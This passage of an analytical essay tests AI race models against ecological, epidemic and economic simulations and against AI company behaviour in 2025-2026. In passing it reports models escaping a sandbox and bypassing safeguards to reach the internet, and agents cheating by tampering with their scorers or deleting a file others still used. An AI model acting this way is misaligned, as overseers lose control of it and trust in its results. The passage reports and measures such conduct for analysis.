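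The shorebird models have had more influence on shellfishing. In *When enough is not enough* (2004), Goss-Custard and colleagues found that the birds need between 2.5 and 7.7 times as much shellfish as they eat over the winter, because they cannot reach or find all of it and they get in one another's way. Regulators in Britain have used simplified versions of the models to work out how much to leave for the birds when setting cockle quotas.

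Porpoises are harder to observe. They flee the noise when crews drive wind turbine foundations into the seabed, and so lose feeding time. Jacob Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues (2018) simulated this for the North Sea. They set the animals' response to noise using acoustic recordings from the construction of Gemini, a Dutch wind farm. With that response, building 65 wind farms had little effect on the simulated population, which declined only if porpoises fled from much farther away.

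Surveys in 2016 and 2022 both estimated roughly 340,000 porpoises in the North Sea. This fits the prediction but only weakly supports it, because the surveys have wide margins of error and nobody knows how many porpoises there would have been without the wind farms. The model's role in policy is also more modest. Wind-farm developers helped pay for the model, and licensing authorities can use its results as one piece of evidence about noise, but no licence is known to have depended on them.

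These models had advantages that race models lack. A redshank faces much the same choice at every low tide, thousands of birds make it, and researchers can watch them through a telescope. The questions were also narrow, such as how many more birds will die if a certain mudflat disappears. Schulze and colleagues found that models that combine people and ecosystems have seldom guided management, and they regard human decisions as far harder to represent than those of animals or plants. AI companies can also read a published prediction and change their behaviour in response.

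### What a race model would have to predict

Nothing in the method limits it to ecology. In a press release about the *Science* article, Grimm's research centre, UFZ (2005), named financial markets and town planning as other possible uses. Modellers can also apply the method to an existing model. In *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012) did this with a simulation of field voles.

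Such a test requires alternative versions of the race model for comparison. Grimm and colleagues (2005) compared several versions, and their later work explains why. They say many modellers borrow a ready-made theory of decisions, such as evolutionary game theory, partly because an established theory seems to need less justification. The test then covers the theory only in combination with many other assumptions. If the basic race model misses a pattern, the fault could lie in the imitation, the winner-takes-all rule, or the payoffs.

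The table compares three explanations of how AI companies behave. The first is the basic race model at its usual settings, for a short race in the dilemma zone. The second is Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which far-sighted firms can slow down together. The third is that there is no race, and each company acts on its own view of the risks and on what happens to it. Most entries are inferences from each model's rules, not published forecasts.

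| Pattern | Basic race model | Far-sighted firms | No race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies want everyone to slow down but keep going themselves | Expected | Expected if they are stuck in a race | Not expected |
| Companies change their safety efforts after a rival does | Rare | Expected | Only if the same events affect both |
| Safety commitments lapse if a rival is unsafe | No use for them | Expected | Possible |
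| A company near the front delays a model for safety | Almost never | Expected if rivals slow down too | Expected if the risk seems high |
| Companies differ in safety for years | Hardly at all | Hardly at all between similar firms | Expected |
| Leaders do more safety work than laggards | Never, if they started level | No clear prediction | Expected if their AI is more dangerous |

The predictions should ideally come before the evidence. Much of the evidence here was already public, so a match supports the model less than it would in a planned test.

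### What AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

There is plenty of evidence that people in the industry want everyone to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Development continued. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AI agents at OpenAI were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked, while the company's chief scientist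 hoped for a slowdown.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore asking for a wait four to six times as long as the one it follows alone, as a company in a dilemma would. But a company might also do this if it wanted to try a milder rule first, or if it expected a strict law to hurt its rivals more than itself.

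This pattern is evidence against the innovation zone, where companies have no commercial reason to ask for joint limits, but it cannot distinguish the basic race model from Fudenberg and Koh's. To tell those two apart, a regulator would have to see what companies do once they know their rivals have slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma they would speed up again, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model they could stay slow. Regulators cannot observe this because no agreement to slow down exists. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described to employees three proposals that the industry has discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that the company will have difficulty getting all the leading developers to agree.

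#### Do companies follow one another?

The slowdowns of 2026 look at first like companies copying one another's caution. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a September delay after a model bypassed its safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic postponed its own training in November.

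But both companies were building similar systems and could see similar dangers, so the same events could have led each to slow down regardless of what the other did. OpenAI's pause also followed its own accident. The basic race model leaves out this kind of learning, because its companies revise their strategies by comparing earnings, and a disaster leaves a company without the means to learn from it.

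In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a form of imitation that would suit an evolutionary model better. He writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. If this is right, companies do copy a successful rival's strategy, but here that strategy is the safer one, and it succeeds because it attracts talented staff. The basic race model doesn't include this benefit. Amodei has a stake in this account, but researchers could check it by recording when each company adopted a practice and what had changed for its rivals just before.

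It is harder to find out whether companies cut safety work when a rival releases a model. The 2025 reports that OpenAI had shortened its testing to stay ahead of competitors fit the idea, but they cover one company. Releases often come close together. On the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, the five newest reports on Google and OpenAI models are all dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. When companies release models this often, some releases will coincide by chance. A fairer test would compare a company's testing time for models released shortly after a rival's with that for its other models. Companies have the dates needed for this test, but most of them are not public.

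#### Commitments with an exit

Some companies have stated in their safety policies that their caution depends on what their rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision.

These clauses resemble the Conditionally Safe strategy. They are hard to explain with the basic race model, in which this strategy loses short races and so should be rare. But far-sighted firms have a good reason to announce that they will respond to a rival, since the threat may deter the rival from acting unsafely.

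Anthropic instead reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would be small if another developer had already created the danger. A company that cared only about preventing harm, and not at all about winning, could write the same clause. The two motives would lead to different behaviour if a rival's unsafe product were commercially successful but not very dangerous, because only a company concerned with winning would relax its standards. A reckless but weak product would give neither company much reason to relax its standards, because it would neither threaten to win the race nor make their safeguards pointless.

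#### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay would last longer if necessary. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, from the business newspaper Yicai (2026), adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related projects.

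At its usual settings, the basic race model predicts almost 100% unsafe development in the dilemma zone. Given that prediction, it would be very surprising if a leading company voluntarily slowed down, though how surprising depends on how much the company lost by the delay.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In it, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay. Research can continue while pretraining waits, so the company loses much less than six weeks. The 14-day wait before using new models for research would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all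 office work by about four. Nobody can yet validate this model either, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

If the estimate is roughly right, the delay is weak evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice a lot for safety, but better evidence against the winner-takes-all assumption. In the basic race model, a company that finishes three days late gets nothing, even after a race of several years. Amodei presumably does not believe that about his own company, or he would not have chosen a delay he considers very substantial.

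Several other explanations fit equally well. The delay may have been good for business. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although Amodei published other plans in the same essay and one morning's price is a poor measure of the delay's effect. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage of training them. OpenAI had also slowed down, which would have made a delay less risky. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and Altman had said in September that the shift towards safety would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

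Anthropic's records could rule out some of these explanations. If the company had planned in the summer to start pretraining in November and had reserved the computers, the delay was real. If the computers were always going to be busy until January, there was no delay for a race model to explain.

#### Differences between developers

When companies in the basic race model imitate each other and only rarely try a strategy at random, nearly all of them follow the same strategy. Large, lasting differences between real companies would therefore count against the model.

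Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* seems to show such differences. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The seven models that cheated least were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. xAI's Grok 4.7 did even worse, cheating in 50.9% of runs.

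But the tracker measures how models behave, which is only loosely related to how much safety work a company does. A company may work hard to prevent cheating and fail, or avoid it by luck. Google's models are the clearest example. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. That range is far wider than the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and the leader. Differences in size, age and training method could explain much of the variation among Google's models.

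The choice of test matters too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated. A researcher who used only that result might conclude that developers are all alike. Neither test measures effort, so neither can support or undermine the basic race model yet.

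### Could the model be adjusted to fit?

Taken at face value, the clauses and the training delay are evidence against the basic race model at its usual settings. A defender of the model could lower the selection intensity. With the values fitted to the race experiment, 13% to 64% of choices are safe, depending on the risk, so one cautious company would not be surprising. A defender could also assume a disaster probability above 78%, which puts the race in the compliance zone.

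Each change is reasonable by itself, since nobody has measured either number for AI companies. However, the same settings have to explain all the patterns. A disaster probability of 90% would explain the delay, but companies that copied one another would then have no lasting incentive to hurry, and the pressure that 1,386 employees complained about would be unexplained. More random choice would explain almost any mixture of behaviour, and would make the model's forecasts less useful to a government that wants to know what a policy would change.

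An ecologist would probably try changing the rules first. Companies in a revised model could learn from their own accidents, attract staff by being safe, or lose only a little of the prize if they finished slightly late. The ecologist would base each change on an observation and would need to test it against a different pattern, since an observation can't confirm a rule that was based on it.

### The test that would separate the models

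The difference in safety work between leaders and laggards would be the most useful pattern to measure, because the models make opposite predictions about it. In the basic race model, companies start level and can get ahead only by skipping safety, so the leader is the one that has skipped more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, weaker teams skimp more on safety if each team knows only its own capability. The tentative finding that people took more risks when they fell behind is consistent with Armstrong's prediction.

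No public data settle the matter. Anthropic transferred more than 100 employees, but researchers would need figures for the rest of its staff to estimate what share of its work goes to safety. Its rivals would also have to publish comparable numbers, and companies may define safety work differently.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. In their hypothetical example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 4% on other research, including safety, and 4% on systems that block misuse. Larsen and Dean want these figures in order to slow AI development, but researchers could also use them to see whether the share of computing power a company spends on safety rises or falls as it loses its lead.

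A better test would follow each company over time and look at what it does after a rival overtakes it. Comparing companies with one another would not be enough, because a rich company may be both ahead and careful, and another may be ahead because it took risks earlier. Five companies reporting every quarter for two years would provide 40 observations, but far fewer independent ones, since the companies respond to the same news. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety work needs people more than computers.

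Race modellers could prepare for such data now by publishing, for each version of their model, how the safety share should change when a company falls behind, when a rival slows down and when an accident happens. They would first have to fix, or at least narrow down, the selection intensity and the disaster probability. A version that predicted all three changes correctly would deserve more trust than one that only reproduced risky behaviour, and a government could reject the others without settling how likely a disaster is.

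## What happened when epidemic simulations guided policy?

Epidemic simulations have influenced governments far more directly than the ecologists' models of shorebirds and porpoises. In Britain they helped persuade ministers to order the slaughter of healthy livestock during the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak and to restrict everyone's social contacts in March 2020. The modellers knew how each disease spread and received new data every day. Even so, experts still dispute whether the slaughter was necessary, and far more people died in 2020 than the best-known simulation had projected under measures like the government's.

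### The contiguous cull of 2001

Foot-and-mouth is a highly contagious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs. Thrusfield, in *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making*, traces the 2001 epidemic to a pig farm, where the animals had probably eaten illegally imported meat. The virus had spread widely through sheep markets before anyone noticed it. There were 2,026 outbreaks in all.

The usual response is to find infected animals, kill them and bury them within 24 hours. Kahn (2009), in *Modeling disease spread*, writes that the agriculture ministry was unprepared and its early efforts were sluggish, which is partly why an ad hoc group of mathematical modellers came to help design the policy. Three teams modelled the outbreak while it was under way:

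| Team | How the model represents farms | How infection spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial College London | Equations for the numbers of infected and uninfected farms, and of linked pairs | Mostly between nearby farms |
| Cambridge and Edinburgh | Each farm separately, with its location and its numbers of cattle and sheep | By chance, more often between farms that are large or close together |
| Government veterinary laboratory and Massey University | Each farm separately, with its location | By several routes, such as animal movements, local contact and wind |

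The second is often called the Keeling model after one of its builders, and Tildesley, Probert and Woolhouse (2017) describe it in detail in *Mathematical Models of the Epidemiology and Control of Foot-and-mouth Disease*. Despite their differences, all three models supported killing animals on some farms before the animals showed signs of disease. In late March the government set a target of 24 hours for slaughter on infected farms and 48 hours on the farms next to them. The slaughter on neighbouring farms became known as the contiguous cull.

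The argument for the cull depends on how far the virus usually travels. Suppose each infected farm infects two others on average, 1.2 of them next door. If the cull always reaches the neighbours before they infect anyone else, only 0.8 farms are left to pass the disease on, and the epidemic shrinks. If only 0.8 are next door, 1.2 are left and the epidemic keeps growing, however many healthy animals the government kills next door. The modellers estimated these distances from the reports of vets, who often couldn't be sure which farm had infected which. The models all drew on data from the same outbreak, so their agreement didn't show that the reports were right.

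The main alternative was vaccination. According to the University of Warwick, where some of the modellers later worked, vaccination was ruled out in 2001 because infected carriers were difficult to tell from vaccinated animals.

Kahn attributes the deaths of nearly six million animals to the contiguous cull, although that figure seems to cover the whole outbreak, including animals on infected farms. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, put the total killed at about ten million. They complain that "unvalidated predictive models" drove the policy and accuse the modellers of scientific opportunism. Veterinary critics also pointed out that new infections were already falling, or about to fall, when the contiguous cull began. The ban on moving animals and faster slaughter on infected farms could therefore explain much of the decline.

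An early peak doesn't prove that the cull was useless, since the epidemic might have declined more slowly without it. In 2009 Tildesley, Keeling and two colleagues defended the policy in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*. In their simulations, a national contiguous cull reduced the total number of farms that lost their animals, even though officials in 2001 had tended to cull the lowest-risk neighbours first. But they used the kind of model the critics distrusted, so the result cannot show that the model was right about how the disease spread. A more direct test is to compare areas that culled neighbours thoroughly with areas that did not, though this would mislead if the thorough areas also killed infected animals faster.

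### How Report 9 simulated the coronavirus

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, presented simulations of COVID-19 in Great Britain and the United States. The Imperial College team adapted a program it had built years earlier to plan for pandemic influenza.

The program simulates individual people who live in households, may attend a school or workplace, and meet others at random in the community, especially those who live nearby. An infected person can pass on the virus in any of these places. About a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. People's ages and household sizes came from census data, and their work locations came from commuting data.

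The team assumed that each early case infects 2.4 others on average and that 0.9% of infected people die. It then adjusted when the simulated epidemic began so that it matched the deaths recorded by 14 March, two days before publication.

A policy enters the simulation as a change in contacts. Social distancing for everyone, for instance, cuts contacts at work by 25% and contacts in the community by 75%, but raises contacts at home by 25%. These percentages were educated guesses, since no country had tried such measures for long. The main projections for Great Britain were:

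| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Three months of isolating the sick and quarantining their households, with the over-70s distancing for a month longer | About 250,000 | About 8 times capacity |
| Isolation and quarantine, with distancing for everyone switched on and off over two years | 44,000–120,000 | 0.7 to 3.4 times capacity |
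| The same, with schools and universities also closing | 5,600–48,000 | 0.2 to 1.1 times capacity |

The ranges in the last two rows come from varying the number of people each early case infects (2.0 to 2.6) and the number of intensive care patients that triggers distancing.

Closing schools helps a great deal in the two-year strategy but does harm in the three-month one, where adding it to the measures in the second row lowers the share of deaths prevented from about half to under a third. Stronger temporary measures leave more people without immunity, so a larger wave follows when the measures end. As in the basic race model, whether a policy helps or harms can depend on the circumstances. Ferguson and colleagues could explain the reversal because they knew how immunity affects an epidemic.

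### How the results reached ministers

Ministers learned of such results through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government in a crisis. One of its subgroups compared the work of several modelling teams. Neil Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Imperial was never SAGE's only source of advice and that no other country had used as many modelling groups.

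Until mid-March, the UK government planned to slow the epidemic without stopping it. Ferguson and colleagues write that they had rejected this approach only "in the last few days", after new evidence from Italy and the UK doubled their estimate of demand for intensive care and the health service became more certain about its capacity. On the day they published, the government advised people to isolate if ill, quarantine with their households and avoid social contact. It imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

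The doubled estimate alone can't explain the change of policy. By the report's figures, even half the demand expected under the best three-month strategy would have been four times what hospitals could handle. If planners had known hospital capacity earlier, they could have seen the problem without waiting for the new estimate.

*Report 9* also goes beyond projections to recommend suppression, meaning measures strong enough to make case numbers fall, as "the only viable strategy at the current time". Yet Ferguson and colleagues explicitly left out the economic and ethical consequences. The Treasury didn't fill this gap by modelling the epidemic and the economy together, according to the Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy-makers approach the economic response to Covid-19*. Han and colleagues' welfare calculations have a similar gap because they count only developers' earnings.

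### When a scenario is mistaken for a forecast

The figure of 510,000 deaths describes what would happen if the government did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour, which *Report 9* calls "unlikely". People often cite it as a forecast that proved far too high, but a lower death toll after a lockdown doesn't refute it.

The figure also hardly depends on the simulation's detail. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and each early case infects 2.4 others, a textbook formula predicts that 88% of people will eventually be infected. With a population of about 65 million and a death rate of 0.9% among those infected, that gives about 515,000 deaths. The simulation had 81% of people infected and gave almost the same total. Its detail was useful mainly for comparing measures, such as closing schools or quarantining households.

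A fairer test compares actual deaths with the scenario closest to what happened, and on this test the simulation was too optimistic. With all four measures in place, *Report 9* projected at most 48,000 deaths in the whole of Great Britain over two years, and that total assumed the most infectious version of the virus and the latest start to distancing. Figures in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19* imply that England alone had about 48,000 deaths within a few months, by 1 July 2020, although the government had gone further than the four measures and told most people to stay at home.

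Readers could make the same mistake with race models. If a model predicts almost 100% unsafe development without regulation, safer behaviour after a government introduces regulation would not refute it, but the same behaviour without regulation would be better evidence against it.

### Varying 19 of 940 parameters

The simulation takes 940 input parameters. In 2021 a group of computational scientists published an analysis of how uncertainty about these parameters affects projected deaths. With advice from the Imperial team, they set aside those that were irrelevant or unlikely to matter, such as the ones for vaccination. They tested 60 of the rest, then varied 19 together, running the simulation 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios included all four measures, but in one the virus was more infectious and distancing started only after more patients were in intensive care.

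Just three parameters accounted for about half the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one, not counting interactions. They were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), how much social distancing reduces contacts, and how long sick people wait before isolating.

*Report 9* gave 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few produced roughly 45,000 to 50,000. Relative to their averages, deaths varied three times as much as the inputs in this scenario and twice as much in the looser one.

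Even this wide spread did not match the recorded deaths well, because the simulated epidemic took off too late. The start of the epidemic was one of the conditions the group had kept fixed, so a government that looked only at the range of results would still have been too confident. Relying only on the basic race model's heat maps would lead to the same overconfidence, because the assumption that the winner takes everything is fixed in all of them.

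The ranking of the strategies was more stable than the death counts. Ferguson and colleagues tried 20 combinations of infectiousness and the threshold for starting distancing. Projected deaths with all four measures together varied more than eightfold across these combinations, but were always lower than with either set of three measures the team tested. A minister could therefore rely on the simulation more for choosing between these strategies than for predicting how many people would die.

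Outsiders could not inspect the simulation program when the government acted on its results. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, later provided the files behind the main tables and a certificate from an independent check. Han and colleagues' model is easier to inspect because they published its formulas.

### What the public inquiry concluded

In November 2025 the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, published *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her report on how the government made decisions. She concludes that SAGE worked well and gave high-quality advice under intense pressure (Hallett, 2025). SAGE met 105 times in just over two years. Its modelling subgroup had existed before the pandemic, so, unlike in 2001, the government did not have to assemble one during the crisis.

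Hallett also found that the experts had worked too separately. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling subgroup, said its links with the behavioural scientists were "non-existent initially". The same problem returned during the 2022 mpox outbreak. SAGE also recruited its participants through existing networks and professional connections, according to the inquiry's summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Teams recruited this way may share more assumptions than one would expect from the number of teams.

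Ministers also made the modellers' work harder. openDemocracy reports Medley's evidence that the government didn't tell the modellers about its policies or what outcome it would consider a success. Modellers can't find the best policy without knowing what it is meant to achieve.

Some of the most important mistakes were scientific. BBC News reports that key advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus spread. The assumptions in *Report 9* imply that cases double about every five days, which is a sevenfold increase over two weeks. If cases double every three days, the increase is 25-fold. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told the inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave.

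The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the criticism that the lockdown was a mistake, but concluded that it came a week too late. According to its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling shows that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July 2020. The executive summary of Hallett's report went further, saying that modelling had "established" this.

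In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the word overstated the certainty of the result. It had also learned from Ferguson that the figure came from a scenario in which both the mandatory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March started a week earlier. The inquiry, despite having years to study the evidence, had presented the figure as the effect of moving only the lockdown. Connah replied for the inquiry, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that the wording was "too definitive" but that its conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence. He also noted that the academic paper behind the figure had not made the scenario clear.

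### What race modellers would need

Epidemic modellers start with a well-established mechanism. A virus passes from infected people or animals to susceptible ones, and fewer contacts mean fewer infections. Modellers may still get the rate of spread wrong. By contrast, AI race modellers have yet to show that companies copy whoever earns more, or that skipping safety work makes them faster.

New data also arrive much sooner in an epidemic than in an AI race. People fall ill within days of infection, so Ferguson and colleagues could learn from hospital records within a few weeks whether the epidemic was growing faster than expected. An AI race may last for years, and companies do not publish how much safety work they skip, so a modeller may not discover a mistake until the policy has been in force for a long time.

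In both epidemics, several teams modelled the same outbreak and the same choice of measures, so their results could be compared. The independently built race models mostly address different questions. No government is known to have asked the modellers to assess one proposed rule together, or to have a standing group that could organise a joint assessment. Such an assessment would cost little compared with most AI research. The modellers could start with a proposed waiting period before companies use new AI systems internally, and each team could state in advance which results from its model would lead it to advise against the rule.

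Such a group would still have to predict how people respond, which is what epidemic modellers handled worst. Two of the three most influential parameters in the Imperial simulation concern behaviour, and the percentages for social distancing were guesses. Epidemic modellers could combine these guesses with measurements of the virus, but in a race model nearly everything depends on how companies respond to one another. The group would therefore need people who know how AI companies decide when to release a model, and need them from the start. The modelling subgroup in 2020 did not start with comparable expertise in behaviour.

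## What happened when agent-based models reached economic policy?

Agent-based models simulate individual agents and show the combined result of their interactions. Governments now routinely base epidemic control decisions on them, but their use in economic and financial policy has been "modest to-date" (Axtell and Farmer, 2025, *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*). The economic models still resemble AI race models more closely than the epidemic models do, because their agents compete for money and may change their behaviour when a government changes the rules.

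### Nasdaq's switch to cents

In early 2001, prices on the Nasdaq stock market still moved in steps of a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, ordered a switch to cents. Nasdaq worried that the change might harm its market and commissioned a simulation. Axtell and Farmer write that the order came before the simulation, but Outkin (2012), in *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*, recalls that when he and his colleagues began work, nobody knew whether or when the switch would happen. Either way, the regulator made the decision, and the simulation could help Nasdaq prepare for it.

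The simulation follows the dealers and investors who trade a single stock. Some investors compare its price with what they think it is worth, while others follow recent price movements. Nasdaq supplied records that outsiders can rarely get, which identified the dealers in each trade. The modellers used these records to match the sizes and prices of real trades and to reconstruct individual dealers' strategies. They also let some simulated dealers learn, to look for strategies that nobody had yet discovered in the real market.

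Nasdaq began the switch on 12 March 2001. Darley and Outkin (2007), in *Validation*, compare six predictions with what followed, and Outkin later summarized the results:

| Prediction | Outcome in Outkin's summary |
|---|---|
| Prices reflect a stock's value less well | Strong but indirect evidence |
| Trading volume rises by 15% to 600% | No result given |
| No clear effect on investors' wealth | Not all types of investor benefited |
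| Dealers' strategies change abruptly | "Unambiguous support" |
| Quotes bunch at certain values more often | Nasdaq's own study found bunching |
| "Parasitic" strategies, which exploit other traders' orders, work better | More traders stepped ahead of customers' orders |

The simulation's builders made this comparison themselves, and some of the predictions were hard to get wrong. The volume forecast would have been right whether volume rose by a fifth or increased sixfold. Dealers' strategies had already changed abruptly in 1997, when Nasdaq moved from eighths to sixteenths.

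The prediction about parasitic strategies was more specific. Suppose a customer offers to buy 1,000 shares at $20. A trader who wants to buy first has to offer a higher price, which costs at least $62.50 extra when prices are in sixteenths of a dollar but only $10 when they are in cents. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of this effect before the rule changed, which is the kind of success a government would want from a race model. It is harder to say how much of the later change in trading came from the switch to cents, since computers were also getting faster.

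### A cap on large mortgages

In October 2014 the Bank of England began limiting the share of new mortgages that could be 4.5 or more times the borrower's income. Two years later, Baptista, Farmer and colleagues (2016) simulated a similar cap in *Macroprudential Policy in an Agent-Based Model of the UK Housing Market*.

According to *Making a breach*, Plassard's history of such models at the Bank, the simulation has 10,000 households, including tenants, owner-occupiers and "buy-to-let" investors, who buy homes to rent them out. The modellers set the households' characteristics and behaviour mostly from surveys and housing market data. They then checked whether the simulation produced booms and busts of varying size and length, as the real market does. When they changed the simulation so that investors no longer bought because prices were rising or sold because prices were falling, the cycles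 almost disappeared. In a survey for the Bank, about 60% of investors said they would sell if prices fell by more than 10%, which gives some support to this account of their behaviour.

The simulated cap allowed at most 15% of new mortgages to be 3.5 or more times the borrower's income, and it made house price growth steadier. It was stricter than the real 2014 rule, which counted mortgages as large only from 4.5 times income. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the existing cap was working.

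According to Axtell and Farmer, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee saw results from the model when it was considering changes to lending requirements. The model came too late to influence the cap's introduction, but it could have helped the committee decide whether to change the cap. Plassard calls agent-based models a "marginal tool" at the Bank, which used them for policy on financial stability and not for setting interest rates.

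Later versions of the model were better at revealing side effects. *Heterogeneous effects and spillovers of macroprudential policy in an agent-based model* (Carro, Hinterschweiger and colleagues, 2022) found that limits on owner-occupiers' mortgages can also affect tenants, because investors then own more of the homes. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) reports that central banks in Denmark, Italy and Spain have adapted the British model and that mortgage limits dampen price cycles in these versions too. All these versions descend from the same model, so their results are not independent.

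### Forecasting Austria and Canada

Most early models of whole economies were built only to reproduce "stylized facts", such as the existence of booms and busts or of a few very large firms. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* by Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) describes the harder test of forecasting. They simulated the Austrian economy with one agent for each of its nearly nine million people and more than half a million businesses. They made forecasts from 39 starting points between 2010 and 2019, running the simulation 500 times from each.

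The table compares the typical errors of their GDP forecasts, in percent, with those of four other methods. Its figures are absolute errors, calculated from the relative errors that Poledna and colleagues published.

| Method | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Growth predicted only from its own last value | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Equilibrium model, in which people plan ahead | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
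| Eight variables predicted from one another's last values | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| The same, with long-run relationships between the variables | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The agent-based model does no better than the simplest method, which predicts growth from a single number. Its error three years ahead is half that of the fourth method, but none of its differences from these two methods is statistically significant for GDP. Ten years of data contain only three separate three-year periods, so even a large difference could be due to chance.

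The test was also easier than real forecasting. Poledna and colleagues used final, revised statistics, whereas a real forecaster would have to wait four to five years for Austria's tables of trade between industries. The test period lies between the financial crisis and the pandemic, so it shows little about how the model would perform during a sudden change. In an earlier version, Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) wrote that the model could "significantly outperform" its standard rivals in the long run, but the published version claims only that it can compete with them.

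The Bank of Canada adapted the Austrian model to Canada's economy. *CANVAS* (2022) describes the resulting model, which bases firms' pricing behaviour on evidence from surveys and laboratory experiments. The Bank's researchers later used the model to explain Canada's inflation after the pandemic. According to Borsos and colleagues, they traced the inflation's origins to the lifting of restrictions in mid-2020. But when *CANVAS* appeared, the Bank's economic projections relied mainly on two other models, and Borsos and colleagues still describe the use of agent-based models in monetary policy as "not yet widespread".

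Payment systems are an exception. More than 90 central banks have licensed Bank of Finland simulation software that includes agent-based simulators. Central banks write many of the rules for payment systems and can see the payments, so modellers have to guess much less than they do about house buyers or AI companies.

### Many settings, one result

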